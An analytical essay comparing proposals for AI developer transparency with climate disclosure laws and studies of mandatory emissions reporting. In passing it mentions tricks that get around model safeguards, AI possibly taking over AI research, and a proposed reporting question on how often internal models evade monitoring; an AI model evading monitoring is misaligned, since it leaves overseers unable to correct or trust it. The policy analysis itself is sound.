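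Rivals could benefit from some of the answers. A company might speed up its own work if it learned that a competitor had moved much of its computing power to internal research. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing high-level summaries and giving details to regulators or trusted evaluators, but they leave the exact division to later research. They also don't estimate what the reports would cost.

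False reports are a more serious problem, because outsiders can't test an internal model themselves. Charnock and colleagues are too optimistic in thinking that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record could be used against them later. It can be used that way only if somebody discovers that it is false. Their example of outside access is more persuasive. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment.

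### Incidents

An incident report can warn other developers about a problem they share, since a trick that gets around one model's safeguards often works on others. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends giving safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. Bommasani and colleagues would make reporting compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. They want agencies with relevant expertise to see the reports, and suggest that officials could share anonymised findings with the rest of the industry.

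Incident reporting is among the easiest duties to satisfy by answering "none", because a company that has had no incidents has nothing to report. The panel recommends starting with a narrow list of reportable events, so that trivial reports don't bury serious ones. It concedes that even mandatory systems miss many events, as with bad reactions to vaccines. To encourage reporting, it proposes incentives such as the confidentiality that the American aviation system gives to people who report safety problems.

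Ball's draft defines critical safety incidents but leaves each developer to set its reporting commitments in its own framework. Anthropic's 2025 outline doesn't mention incident reports.

### Training data and computing power

The California panel gives four reasons to disclose how developers obtain training data. Copyright owners want to know whether a company used their work, competition officials may worry about exclusive data deals, investigators look for images of child abuse, and security experts need to know whether someone could have planted harmful material. But a detailed list of sources would also help rivals and authors who want to sue.

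A duty to describe training data leaves a company free to choose its sources, although "none" is never a truthful answer because every model has training data. Copyright owners need the description to be public, but a regulator or auditor could check the data for planted material in private. Ball's draft requires only a description of how a company controls the provenance of its datasets, and Anthropic's outline leaves training data out. Much of the public interest in training data concerns copyright and competition, which have little to do with catastrophic risk, so separate laws may suit those issues better.

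Data on computing power is mainly useful for forecasting. Charnock and colleagues ask what share of the computing power a company uses to run models internally goes to models doing privileged work. A rising share could be an early sign that AI is taking over AI research. Publishing the share could encourage a race, so it is safer to give it to a regulator, and the public could receive a rough trend. A company that doesn't use models in this way can answer zero, but the others would have to measure the share by a common method.

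### Outside evaluators

Bommasani and colleagues would have developers disclose how much time and access outside evaluators received, who paid them, and what they were forbidden to say. These details matter because an evaluator who had a model for three days, was paid by its developer and needed permission to publish deserves less trust than one who worked freely for two months. Publishing them would give attackers almost no help. A developer could also report that no outsider tested the model.

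Beyond disclosure, the panel supports a "safe harbor" that would protect independent evaluators from retaliation by AI companies. Companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, and researchers who ignore them risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for such protection. A safe harbor required by law would be a substantive rule, because it would limit what a company may do to people who test its models.

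### Free descriptions or fixed metrics

Anthropic argues against rigid government standards because evaluation methods go out of date within months. Charnock and colleagues unintentionally support this point. They want companies to report scores on tests such as RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which measure skill at AI research and software engineering, but they acknowledge that the best models may be approaching the maximum score. If a law named these tests, companies could soon be reporting nearly identical scores.

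Free-form descriptions are hard to compare or disprove. McCaslin and colleagues' checklist reduces that problem by specifying which questions developers should answer about a test, without specifying which test to run. It doesn't give readers a simple ranking of companies, but a ranking based on an outdated test would be worse than none. A fixed metric is easier to justify for quantities that will remain meaningful for years, such as the number of serious incidents.

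### Public or confidential

Bommasani and colleagues often favour publication because journalists, academics and members of the public tend to notice harms first, and governments have few staff to look for them. Companies reply that openness can expose secrets. The panel answers that a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and can give sensitive commercial information to a government that keeps it secure. It also believes that the industry is so immature that companies could be more open without becoming less secure or innovative. The panel did not measure this, and the claim fits general descriptions of safety work much better than details of monitoring systems.

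A more radical proposal is to make openness the default. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this would make rules on AI alignment much easier to write and enforce. The post also objects that evaluators such as METR currently have to justify each piece of information before publishing it. The objection is reasonable, since a company with something to hide can demand that justification. But full openness would also let anyone copy the most effective training methods, including people with no interest in safety.

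The *AI 2040 transparency plan* considers who should see algorithmic secrets and who should have real-time access to data centres, as part of a US-China deal that wouldn't depend on trust. It supplements AI 2040, a project that Kokotajlo has discussed with Lawfare. Real-time access is closer to inspection than to reporting, and goes far beyond the four measures he and Ball proposed in 2024.

Some critics have the opposite worry, that disclosure of any kind will become "transparency washing", where companies publish documents and nothing improves. The panel replies that publication lets governments, journalists and researchers hold companies to account, especially if someone has a concrete plan to analyse the information and act on it. If nobody has such a plan, the critics may well be right. Anthropic itself presented transparency as an interim step in 2025, and by June 2026 it was calling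 for measures beyond transparency.

### Per model or per company

Ball and the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that laws should target companies instead of models, for example any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

Some experts think the computing power used in training is becoming a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's o1-mini was a small model, but it beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding because it did more computation while working out each answer. It is also unclear what should count as training computation, such as a failed run that had to be restarted or the computing used to generate synthetic training data.

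Some risks aren't specific to one model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's security. One model might be a capable agent that lacks information about dangerous biology, while a weaker model has it. Each model could look acceptable in its own report even if the two were dangerous together.

A company-level law also avoids arguments about what counts as a "new" model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers could report regularly on new capabilities and on their tests and precautions, and report major decisions in between. Each public model would need a current specification, but the company could write one for all its models or several.

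Companies might try to escape a spending threshold by dividing their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that there are so few frontier companies that such tricks would be obvious. Another objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan say the leading companies would still need their own rules, but admit that they have no very good answer for the rest.

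Bommasani and colleagues are more sceptical of company-level thresholds. Small companies can build influential models, as China's DeepSeek did, and a threshold based on total company size could catch a large manufacturer that is only experimenting with AI. A threshold based on AI research spending would exclude that manufacturer but still miss small companies with influential models. They also advise against relying on training computation alone, though it might work as a first filter.

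Anthropic would combine several thresholds, including how well a model performs in evaluations. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law triggered by dangerous properties gives developers a reason not to look for them, so the evaluation threshold could backfire.

A law can require some disclosures by company and others by model. Security, internal use and incidents concern the whole company, so regular company reports suit them. Test results belong to a particular version of a model, and are much less informative if readers don't know which version was tested. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could use a model to identify the companies it covers and then regulate those companies' wider activities, which is roughly how California's law works.

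### Where the proposals agree

| Item | Broad agreement | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it, with sensitive parts redacted | Whether the law should make companies follow it |
| Test results | Explain how the developer tests for severe risks | Whether to publish results for every model, and whether to name particular tests |
| Safeguards | Describe them in general terms and keep exploitable details private | How much detail the public needs |
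| Model specification | Where required, publish it and keep it current | Whether to require one at all, and from which companies |
| Internal use | Ball and Charnock and colleagues want developers to explain how they manage the risks | What goes to the public, how often, and whether to require figures |
| Incidents | Developers need a procedure for reporting serious events | Whether the law or the developer sets the terms |
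| Security | Describe general protections and keep specific weaknesses private | How much detail a regulator should receive |
| Training data | Little, since only the California panel makes it a priority | Whether it belongs in a law about catastrophic risk |
| Computing power | Too few proposals cover it | Whether reporting would encourage a race |
| Outside evaluators | Ball and the California panel would disclose their role and any limits on them | Whether developers must use them or protect independent ones |

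## What climate disclosure laws asked for, and what compliance cost

In 2023 California passed two climate disclosure laws, neither of which requires companies to cut their emissions. SB 253 requires companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, calculated by a set method. SB 261 requires them to describe in their own words how climate change could harm them financially and what they are doing about it.

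The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what public companies tell investors, adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024 that included both kinds of question. The European Union's list is much longer. Dean Ball and others who fear that AI reporting will become regulation point to laws like these as a warning.

### Three scopes of emissions

California's Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act (SB 253) sorts emissions into three groups. Scope 1 covers sources the company owns or directly controls, and scope 2 covers the production of the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers the company's other indirect emissions, from suppliers' factories and employees' commutes to customers' use of its products.

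A hypothetical manufacturer that sells two million refrigerators a year at $600 each has revenue of $1.2 billion, which is above SB 253's $1 billion threshold. The conversion factors below are rounded.

| Source | Scope | Calculation | Tonnes of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel for the company's own trucks | 1 | 2 million litres × 2.7 kg | 5,400 |
| Gas burned in its factories | 1 | 80,000 megawatt-hours × 0.18 tonnes | 14,400 |
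| Electricity bought for its factories | 2 | 100,000 megawatt-hours × 0.4 tonnes | 40,000 |
| Steel bought from suppliers | 3 | 100,000 tonnes × 2 tonnes | 200,000 |
| Electricity the refrigerators will use | 3 | 2 million × 3.6 megawatt-hours over their lives × 0.4 tonnes | 2,880,000 |

Scopes 1 and 2 make up less than 2 per cent of the total, and the company can easily shift those emissions to other firms. If it sold its trucks and hired a haulier, its scope 1 emissions would fall by 27 per cent even though the same amount of diesel was burned. Scope 3 includes emissions shifted this way, but it is much harder to measure. The company has receipts for its own diesel, but for steel it must ask the mill for data or use an industry average. Scope 3 also counts emissions twice across the economy, since the mill reports the same tonnes under its own scope 1.

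### A number and an account

SB 253 applies to American companies, listed or private, that do business in California. According to Mayer Brown's *California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), the law's revenue threshold is based on worldwide revenue. Under a draft definition described in Mondaq's *Updated Guidance On Compliance With California's Climate Disclosure Laws* (2025), sales of $735,019 in the state were enough to count as doing business there, which is less than 0.1 per cent of a billion-dollar company's revenue.

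The statute requires companies to follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an accounting standard developed by the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. The California Air Resources Board may not adopt an alternative before 2033. An independent firm must check scope 1 and 2 emissions. At first it gives "limited assurance", reporting only whether it noticed anything wrong. From 2030 it must give "reasonable assurance", which is closer to a financial audit. The maximum penalty is $500,000 a year.

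Every company causes some emissions, so none can truthfully report zero under SB 253. But any truthful figure is lawful, and the statute gives nobody the power to reject one for being too high. Compliance takes time and limits a company's choice of how to calculate its emissions. The legislature eased these demands for scope 3 emissions by letting companies use industry averages and by not penalizing them for wrong figures given in good faith and on a reasonable basis.

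The board relaxed the requirements further for the first reports, due on November 10, 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Defers Scope 1 and Scope 2 GHG Reporting Deadline* (2026), companies could submit a report they had already written for another purpose, with no outside check. A company that was neither collecting the data nor planning to in December 2024 could instead send a letter saying so. SB 253 therefore let these companies report no emissions data for one year, though their letters become public.

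Scope 3 reporting starts in 2027. The board has proposed starting with five of the protocol's fifteen categories: purchased goods and services, fuel and energy, waste, business travel, and commuting. Mondaq's *CARB Previews Next Phase Of SB 253* (2026) reports that staff chose them partly because their data sources and methods are better established. The refrigerator company would have to report emissions from its steel but not from the electricity its refrigerators use or the diesel its hired hauliers burn, so the compulsory figures would cover about 8 per cent of the emissions in the table. Starting with what companies can measure is sensible, but the reported total could badly mislead a reader who took it to be complete. The proposal is at an early stage and may change.

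SB 261 has a lower threshold, $500 million in revenue, and requires a report every two years. Morrison Foerster's *California Air Resources Board Draft Checklist SB 261* (2025) says the report must cover the company's climate-related financial risks and the measures it is taking to reduce and adapt to them. The law's list of possible risks is very broad, including supply chains, employee health, consumer demand and "financial markets and economic health", according to Inside Energy & Environment's *California Legislature Passes Landmark Climate Disclosure Laws* (2023).

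Suppose the refrigerator company writes that a flood could close its main factory and that it has moved its electrical equipment upstairs. A rival on the same river writes that it "monitors weather risks closely". Even if both statements are true, an investor can't tell how much money either company could lose.

SB 253 prescribes how a company measures its emissions but doesn't require it to report what it has done about them. SB 261 gives companies much more freedom over method but requires them to report the measures they have taken to address climate risk, which makes a company with none look careless. SB 261 therefore comes closer to suggesting what companies should do, even though SB 253 looks stricter because it fixes the metric.

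SB 253 is in force, although the board's regulation took effect on October 12, 2026, more than fifteen months after the statutory deadline. A federal appeals court has blocked enforcement of SB 261 while it considers a challenge to both laws.

### The federal rule that never took effect

The SEC's rule required less emissions reporting than SB 253. It required nothing on scope 3. A&O Shearman's *SEC Adopts Climate-Related Disclosure Regime* (2024) notes that only larger companies had to report scopes 1 and 2, and only if the figures were material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider them important. But the rule also covered the board's oversight of climate risk, the company's targets, any internal carbon price (a notional charge per tonne that some companies use in planning), and losses from severe weather.

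The commission adopted the rule by three votes to two, suspended it within a month when opponents sued, and stopped defending it in March 2025. On May 29, 2026, it proposed to withdraw the rule. Its chairman, Atkins, wrote in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure* (2026) that disclosure obligations should "avoid the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior".

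The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) gives the fullest official version of the argument that a reporting duty can effectively regulate conduct. Much of the document concerns the commission's legal powers, but it also discusses the rule's many conditional questions, which apply only if a company has a climate target, for example, or uses an internal carbon price. The commission argues that together these questions form a model of how a company ought to manage climate matters.

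That reading is strained, because the "if" lets a company without a climate target leave the section empty. An unconditional requirement to describe its target would put far more pressure on the company to set one.

The commission's argument about materiality is stronger. To find out whether its emissions are material, a company first has to decide which subsidiaries and buildings to count, choose a standard, and measure. If it then concludes that it has nothing to report, it can lawfully disclose nothing, but it may have spent nearly as much as it would have on full disclosure. The 2024 commission had itself accepted that these costs "could be significant" for companies that ended up disclosing nothing.

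The proposal also includes the opposite argument, that companies might abandon climate targets, or never set them, to avoid having to describe them. If two companies faced the same danger but only one had a plan, that company would have more to report and more to defend in court. The two complaints don't strictly contradict each other, since a rule could push some companies into managing climate risk and deter others, but the commission offers no evidence about which effect would be larger.

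An AI law would repeat this mistake if it required a description only from developers that have a biosecurity team, because developers without such a team would have the least work to do.

### Europe's longer list, and how the EU cut it

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive covers workers' conditions and business ethics as well as the environment. Companies must report how these matters affect their business and how their business affects the world. The accompanying standards, which the European Commission adopted in 2023, contain more than 1,000 data points, though many apply only if the company judges the topic material. The climate standard covers all three scopes of emissions.

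It also requires a company to disclose its transition plan, which explains how the business will adapt to an economy that limits global warming to 1.5 degrees. A company without a plan may say so, but it must then state whether and when it will adopt one. A second directive, on due diligence, required very large companies to adopt a plan and put it into effect. Because the first directive required only disclosure, a critic who treats the two as one "climate reporting regime" will overstate what disclosure did.

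In 2025 and 2026 the EU removed the duty to adopt a transition plan and took most companies out of the reporting directive. According to Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* (2026), the directive previously covered listed companies and any large company that met two of three tests: €25 million in assets, €50 million in turnover, and 250 employees. Now an EU company must report only if it has more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. The SEC estimates that the change removed around 80 per cent of the companies previously covered.

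Regulation Tomorrow's *Omnibus I CSRD and CS3D simplification* (2026) gives two aims for the simplification, to lighten the reporting burden and to reduce "trickle-down" to smaller firms. Trickle-down comes from scope 3 reporting. A refrigerator company needs emissions data from its hinge supplier, so it sends the supplier a questionnaire. The supplier, which may have only 30 employees, ends up doing climate accounting even though no disclosure law applies to it.

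The EU also dropped its planned industry-specific standards and gave companies wider rights to withhold information, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* (2026). The changes took effect on March 18, 2026. Member states have until March 19, 2027, to write the reporting changes into national law, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026).

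Europe's retreat is good evidence that its legislators asked too much of mid-sized companies. The SEC treats it as proof that detailed mandates were a mistake, but it is weaker evidence against detailed questions in general, because the EU still asks them of its largest companies. The retreat is also evidence that mandates can shrink.

### Did climate laws ask about solar power?

According to a remark on Hyperdimensional, very probably Ball's own, many climate transparency laws effectively called for companies to report how much fossil energy they had replaced with solar that year. None of the four regimes above calls for that figure. Several provisions come close, and they differ in what they leave a company free to do.

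| Provision | What it asks | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| European climate standard | Energy used, in megawatt-hours, split into fossil, nuclear and renewable | Disclosure. Any truthful split is lawful |
| SB 253, scope 2 | Emissions from purchased electricity | Disclosure. Any truthful total is lawful |
| SEC rule | Spending on carbon offsets and renewable energy certificates, if they are a material part of a plan to meet a disclosed target | Disclosure. A company with no target reports nothing |
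| California's power content label | An electricity supplier's mix of sources, shown to its customers | Disclosure. A supplier may print "solar: 0%" |
| California's renewable quota | Proof that an electricity supplier bought enough renewable power | Substantive. The quota rises to 60 per cent by 2030 |

The European item is the closest match among the disclosure laws. If a company reports 80,000 megawatt-hours of fossil energy one year and 70,000 the next, with renewables up by 10,000, a reader can work out the answer to Ball's question. But companies report only the energy they used on the form, not their progress or how much fossil energy they replaced.

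Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, companies report Scope 2 emissions in two ways, one based on the average power plant on the local grid and one based on the contracts and certificates the company has bought. Buying certificates for solar power lowers only the second figure. A company that wants to publish a lower figure therefore has a reason to buy certificates, even if spending the money another way would cut emissions more. This is the kind of steering Ball had in mind, and it comes from an accounting convention that the statute adopted by reference.

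Renewable quotas require electricity suppliers to report how much clean power they have bought, and penalize them if they bought too little. The penalty is for missing the quota, so if a legislature repealed the quota and kept the reporting requirement, suppliers could go back to coal as long as they reported it.

Ball's claim that many climate disclosure laws presupposed a company was replacing fossil fuel with solar is not literally true. SB 261 comes closest to presupposing action, but it concerns adapting to risk, and a company could cite a flood wall in response. Ball is right in a looser sense, because SB 253 and the European standards both make companies produce figures that many would not otherwise have calculated, and some of those figures improve when a company makes particular purchases.

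### What compliance cost

The best official cost figures come from the SEC, and they are forecasts because the rule never took effect. In 2024 the commission's staff drew on fees for similar services and on letters from companies and trade groups, whose evidence ranged from survey results to anonymous estimates. The SEC's 2026 proposal mostly adjusts the same numbers for inflation. The 2024 and 2026 commissions disagreed about almost everything else in the rule, including whether the information was worth the money.

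| Item, per company | First year or set-up | Each later year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring and reporting scopes 1 and 2 | $151,000 | $67,000 | 2024 estimate |
| Limited assurance of those figures | | $56,916 | Same source, adjusted for inflation in 2026 |
| Severe weather and related items in the accounts | $526,850 | $395,138 | Same source, adjusted for inflation in 2026 |
| Extra fees for auditing those items | | $24,235 | Same source, adjusted for inflation in 2026 |
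| Collecting suppliers' data | Not required | Not required | No estimate, since the rule left out scope 3 |

The outside check adds about 80 per cent to the yearly cost of measuring emissions, after adjusting for inflation. That is a lot for the weaker kind of assurance, and the stronger kind that SB 253 requires from 2030 will presumably cost more.

Reporting severe weather expenses in the accounts would have cost companies more than five times as much each year as reporting emissions, although it attracted much less public argument. Companies had to report these expenses once they reached 1 per cent of pre-tax profit or loss, with a minimum of $100,000. A fixed threshold like this can be costly even for companies that never reach it. For example, a company with a pre-tax profit of $50 million would have had to report storm damage once it reached $500,000, so its bookkeepers would have had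 to separate storm repairs from ordinary repairs in every building, all year, in case the total reached that amount.

In 2024, the SEC expected the rule's total cost to a company to range from less than $197,000 to more than $739,000 a year, averaged over ten years. It now estimates the total saving from withdrawing the rule at about $4.9 billion a year, or about $724,000 for each of the 6,766 companies it counted. That average is close to the top of the 2024 range, which is surprising because 57 per cent of those companies would not have had to report emissions.

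The estimates also overstate the extra cost for companies that already report voluntarily. One study the commission cites found that more than 90 per cent of S&P 500 companies disclosed scope 1 and 2 emissions in 2024. For these companies, a mandate mostly adds legal risk and a fixed format.

We can't predict from this evidence what SB 253 will cost companies from 2027, when scope 3 reporting begins. A company could estimate the emissions from its steel purchases with a spreadsheet and an industry average, but it would need a whole department to survey thousands of suppliers. The state's own fees are small, estimated by the board in November 2025 at $3,106 a year per company for SB 253 and $1,403 for SB 261. These fees fund the regulator and don't include the cost of the company's own work.

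### Why investors wanted numbers

Fixed metrics cost more to report than narratives, but their defenders think being able to compare companies is worth the expense. In 2024, the SEC said that climate disclosures needed to become more consistent, comparable and reliable. Kathy Fallon of the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, opposed the rule's withdrawal on the same grounds, calling it imperfect but an important step towards consistent information for investors (AP, *SEC moves to repeal rule that requires companies to report greenhouse gas*, 2026).

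The SEC's own data give them some support. About 47 per cent of the annual reports that companies filed in 2024 and 2025 mentioned climate change or a related term. Yet in a separate database of 5,391 companies, only about 23 per cent had published scope 1 or scope 2 emissions figures anywhere for 2023. The two samples differ, and a keyword count doesn't measure the quality of disclosure, but many companies seem to discuss climate risk without giving a number an investor could check.

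The commission replies that the numbers are less comparable than they look, because companies choose their own assumptions and methods. That objection is strong for forecasts of how a business would fare in a warmer world but weak for scope 1, since a litre of diesel emits the same amount of carbon dioxide whoever burns it. Scope 3 falls in between. If every manufacturer uses the industry-average emissions figure for steel, one that pays extra for cleaner steel will look no better than its rivals. As a partial remedy, California's board proposes making companies state what proportion of their scope 3 figures rests on data from suppliers.

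The commission also objects that all shareholders would pay for data that only some investors want, when those investors could buy the data or invest in companies that disclose it voluntarily. National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate Disclosure Rules* (2026) predicts that investors will keep demanding comparable data whether or not the rule survives.

### What carries over to AI

Climate accounting works as well as it does because it has a common unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. A tonne of methane warms the planet about 28 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide over a century, so accountants can count it as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide and add it to the total. Two tonnes do twice as much harm as one, regardless of which company emitted them.

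AI risk has no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. Nobody can convert help with a dangerous virus into an equivalent amount of help with a cyberattack, and a model that scores 40 per cent on a biology test isn't twice as dangerous as one that scores 20 per cent. If a law modelled on SB 253 required each developer to report its "total catastrophic risk", the number would depend almost entirely on the developer's assumptions. The SEC's complaint about false comparability is weak for scope 1 emissions but would be very strong here.

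Computing power measures how much computation went into a model, not how dangerous the model is, even though its exact unit makes it the most tempting substitute for the tonne. A law closer to SB 261 is a more honest way to cover the risks themselves, although its answers are harder to compare.

Another difference is that companies and auditors had used the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, first published in 2001, for two decades before California made it compulsory. Requiring the same method until 2033 is tolerable because the chemistry of burning diesel won't change, but AI tests go out of date far too quickly for a statute to prescribe them for that long.

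AI disclosure laws should pass less of the reporting burden on to other companies than climate laws do, because most of what they cover happens inside the developer. The argument that investors should buy their own information hardly applies to AI, because the people most at risk may not own shares in the developer.

Several features of California's climate disclosure laws would work well for AI. A legislature could start with limited assurance and move to a stricter check once there are enough competent auditors. It could accept reports written for another government, and protect developers who make honest estimates while methods are poor. Just as companies state what share of their emissions data comes from suppliers, an AI developer could state which of its test results come from outside evaluators and which from its own staff.

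The first-year letter may be the most useful of these. When a law adds a question, such as how often an internal model evades monitoring, it could let developers answer "we were not measuring this" for the first reporting cycle. Officials would learn which dangers the industry wasn't tracking before deciding whether to require it.

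## Studies of whether compulsory reporting changed what companies did

Greenhouse gas reporting is a good test of whether disclosure changes conduct, because researchers can often measure a company's emissions before and after it has to publish them. Several studies found that companies cut emissions by about 7 or 8 per cent under reporting laws that didn't require cuts. The evidence is weaker than it looks from these similar figures, and some owners let emissions rise at sites the law didn't cover.

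### Comparing companies inside and outside a law

After a disclosure law takes effect, a company's emissions may fall for unrelated reasons, such as a recession or cheaper natural gas. Researchers therefore subtract the change in emissions at similar companies that the law does not cover, a method called difference-in-differences.

Suppose a law makes large breweries publish how much water they use per barrel and exempts small ones. Before the law, both groups use 100 litres. A few years later, the large breweries use 88 and the small ones 95. The large breweries cut their use by 12 litres, but the small ones cut theirs by 5 without having to report, so the method's estimate of the law's effect is the remaining 7 litres.

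This comparison works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers usually check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years, but they can't rule out that something else affected only one group just as the law took effect.

*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) used the method to study a British law. Two other papers study the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which requires industrial sites to report their emissions if they emit above a threshold, usually 25,000 tonnes a year. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) covers factories and other industrial sites but not power plants. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) covers only power plants.

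| Study | Who had to report | Comparison group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downar and colleagues | 24 listed UK companies, 2009–2018 | 104 listed companies from other EU countries | Emissions about 8% lower |
| Tomar | US industrial sites, 2010–2013 (13,173 yearly records) | Canadian sites (1,540 yearly records) | Emissions 7.9% lower after publication |
| Yang and colleagues | US power plants in the program, 2004–2018 | US power plants outside it (2,055 plants in all) | Carbon dioxide per unit of electricity about 7% lower |

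### The British law

Since 2013, listed companies incorporated in the UK have had to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Many of their plants were already in the EU's carbon market, so a public register listed those plants' emissions. The new law made companies report a total that readers previously had to calculate themselves, by working out which plants a company owned and adding up their emissions.

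Downar and colleagues had unusually good data from the carbon market. Outside verifiers checked each plant's figures in the same way before and after 2013, so a company couldn't make its emissions appear to fall by changing how it estimated them. Emissions also fell by about 10 per cent relative to sales, which suggests that companies weren't simply producing less. Companies with many plants across several countries and industries made smaller cuts.

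British companies' emissions dropped relative to the others' for about two years, and then the gap closed. The sample is small, and the same law introduced other reporting duties, including on environmental matters, which may have contributed to the result.

Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimate that emissions fell by about 16 per cent under the same law. According to Downar and colleagues, that study relies on figures companies volunteered and estimates by private data firms. The lower estimate is more credible because it uses verified emissions.

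### The American program

In 2010, the US Environmental Protection Agency began requiring companies to measure their emissions, but it did not publish the figures until January 2012. The delay let Tomar test whether companies changed when they started measuring or only when other people could see the results. Emissions did not change significantly in the first two years, and then they fell.

This finding casts some doubt on the idea that gathering data is enough to make managers act, as some chief executives said it had with toxic emissions. But few American sites had reported emissions before 2010, so Tomar estimated the earlier figures from records of carbon monoxide, which burning fuel also produces. The result is too imprecise to rule out a small early cut.

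If the finding holds more widely, the confidential summaries that California requires about internal use of AI models are less likely than public reports to change what companies do. But the environmental agency had no emissions limit to enforce through the program. Confidential reports could have much more effect if the official who reads them can suspend a model.

Tomar attributes the cuts to site managers comparing themselves with their competitors. The program publishes details on individual boilers and furnaces, which helps an engineer work out why a rival's plant burns less fuel. Sites that were dirtier than their local competitors in the published 2010 figures made larger cuts in 2012. The 2011 figures were more recent but not yet public, and they did not predict the cuts once Tomar had accounted for the 2010 figures. Sites whose owners often looked up other companies' financial filings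 cut emissions by 7.4 percentage points more than the rest.

Managers also seem to have worried about future laws. The cut was about 5 percentage points larger at sites in states whose senators had voted for climate legislation relatively often. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. When the agency proposed the program, it received 766 letters about the rules for burning fuel, and none came from investors.

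The main weakness of Tomar's study is its comparison with Canada. Any other change after 2011 that affected American industry but not Canadian industry could look like an effect of disclosure. The shale gas boom is an obvious candidate, although Tomar adjusts for regional gas prices. The comparisons among American sites are reassuring because they don't depend on Canada.

*Under Pressure?* (2022), by Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues, reaches a less favourable conclusion about the same program. They found that companies in the program reduced their carbon intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business) more than other companies did, but did not show the same improvement in absolute emissions. The results may differ because Bauckloh and colleagues studied whole companies, while Tomar studied individual sites. A company could cut emissions at one factory and still emit as much as before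 by expanding elsewhere.

### Power plants

Yang and colleagues also measured intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of electricity. NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), a summary of the paper, says that emissions at large plants fell by more than 7 per cent, but that figure is the fall in intensity. A plant that cut its intensity by 7 per cent and generated 10 per cent more power would emit more in total.

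As in Britain, the information was already available, but finding and cleaning the government's published data on power plants took much more work. Yang and colleagues attribute the change to the "raised profile" of the figures. The fall was larger, around 10 per cent, at plants owned by listed companies, which they interpret as a sign of pressure from shareholders or the public. Tomar's results for other industries don't support that explanation.

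Plants in the program were more likely than exempt ones to change their main fuel, particularly if they had burned coal or oil. But gas became much cheaper relative to coal during these years, and large plants may have found it easier to switch. Yang and colleagues reply that the 25,000-tonne threshold was arbitrary, so there was no other reason for a coal plant just above it to switch more often than one just below. This argument is less convincing because their main estimate includes plants of every size, not just those near the threshold. They also count 2010 as a year after the program began, although the public couldn't see the new data until 2012. When they calculated emissions from fuel records instead, the estimated effect fell to about 4 per cent.

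Some reporting laws seem to have had no effect. Yang and colleagues cite research by Daniel Matisoff, who found that state reporting programs made no difference to power plants' emissions. They also cite a study of older disclosure laws for electricity companies, which found that cleaner companies improved while dirtier ones changed little.

### Toxic releases and mine safety

The Toxics Release Inventory, the federal program under which American factories report their toxic emissions, is the most famous success of compulsory reporting. Tomar notes that researchers credit it with a dramatic decline in those emissions. It had advantages that carbon reporting lacks, because the people who breathe the fumes live near the factory and can complain together, and because journalists and campaigners focused on the worst polluters.

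The inventory is also harder to evaluate. Many factories first added up their emissions under this law, so researchers have no reliable figure for emissions before it, and changes in estimating methods account for some of the reported decline. The inventory may well have reduced pollution, but researchers can't tell by how much from the fall in reported totals.

Mine safety offers a cleaner test of whether it matters where information appears. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, required mining companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. These records were already available to the mine safety regulator and the public. Hans Christensen and co-authors (2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not report to the commission. Safety improved at the mines covered by the law,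 although workers' productivity fell. The two kinds of owner may have differed in other ways, such as how much attention they received from regulators and the press.

The laws in the British, power plant and mining studies mostly made companies repeat or reorganise facts that were already public. So a law that makes AI developers publish what they already publish voluntarily could still change their conduct, if it puts the facts where more people will see and compare them.

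### Moving the problem elsewhere

Yang and colleagues' most worrying result is that companies with both reporting and exempt power plants made their reporting plants cleaner, while emissions per unit of electricity at their exempt plants rose by 25 to 56 per cent.

This behaviour also distorts the main estimate. Suppose the large breweries' owners also own some of the small ones and move wasteful production to them. Water use falls from 100 litres to 97 at the large breweries and rises from 100 to 103 at the small ones. The difference-in-differences estimate of the law's effect would be a saving of 6 litres, even though average use across the two groups hasn't changed. Part of the 7 per cent effect at power plants may likewise reflect exempt plants getting dirtier.

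The effect on the climate is probably smaller than those percentages suggest, because exempt plants are usually small. A plant that emits a million tonnes a year and becomes 7 per cent cleaner cuts its emissions by 70,000 tonnes if it generates as much power as before. An exempt plant that emits 16,000 tonnes could increase its emissions by 56 per cent, stay just below the threshold, and add only about 9,000 tonnes.

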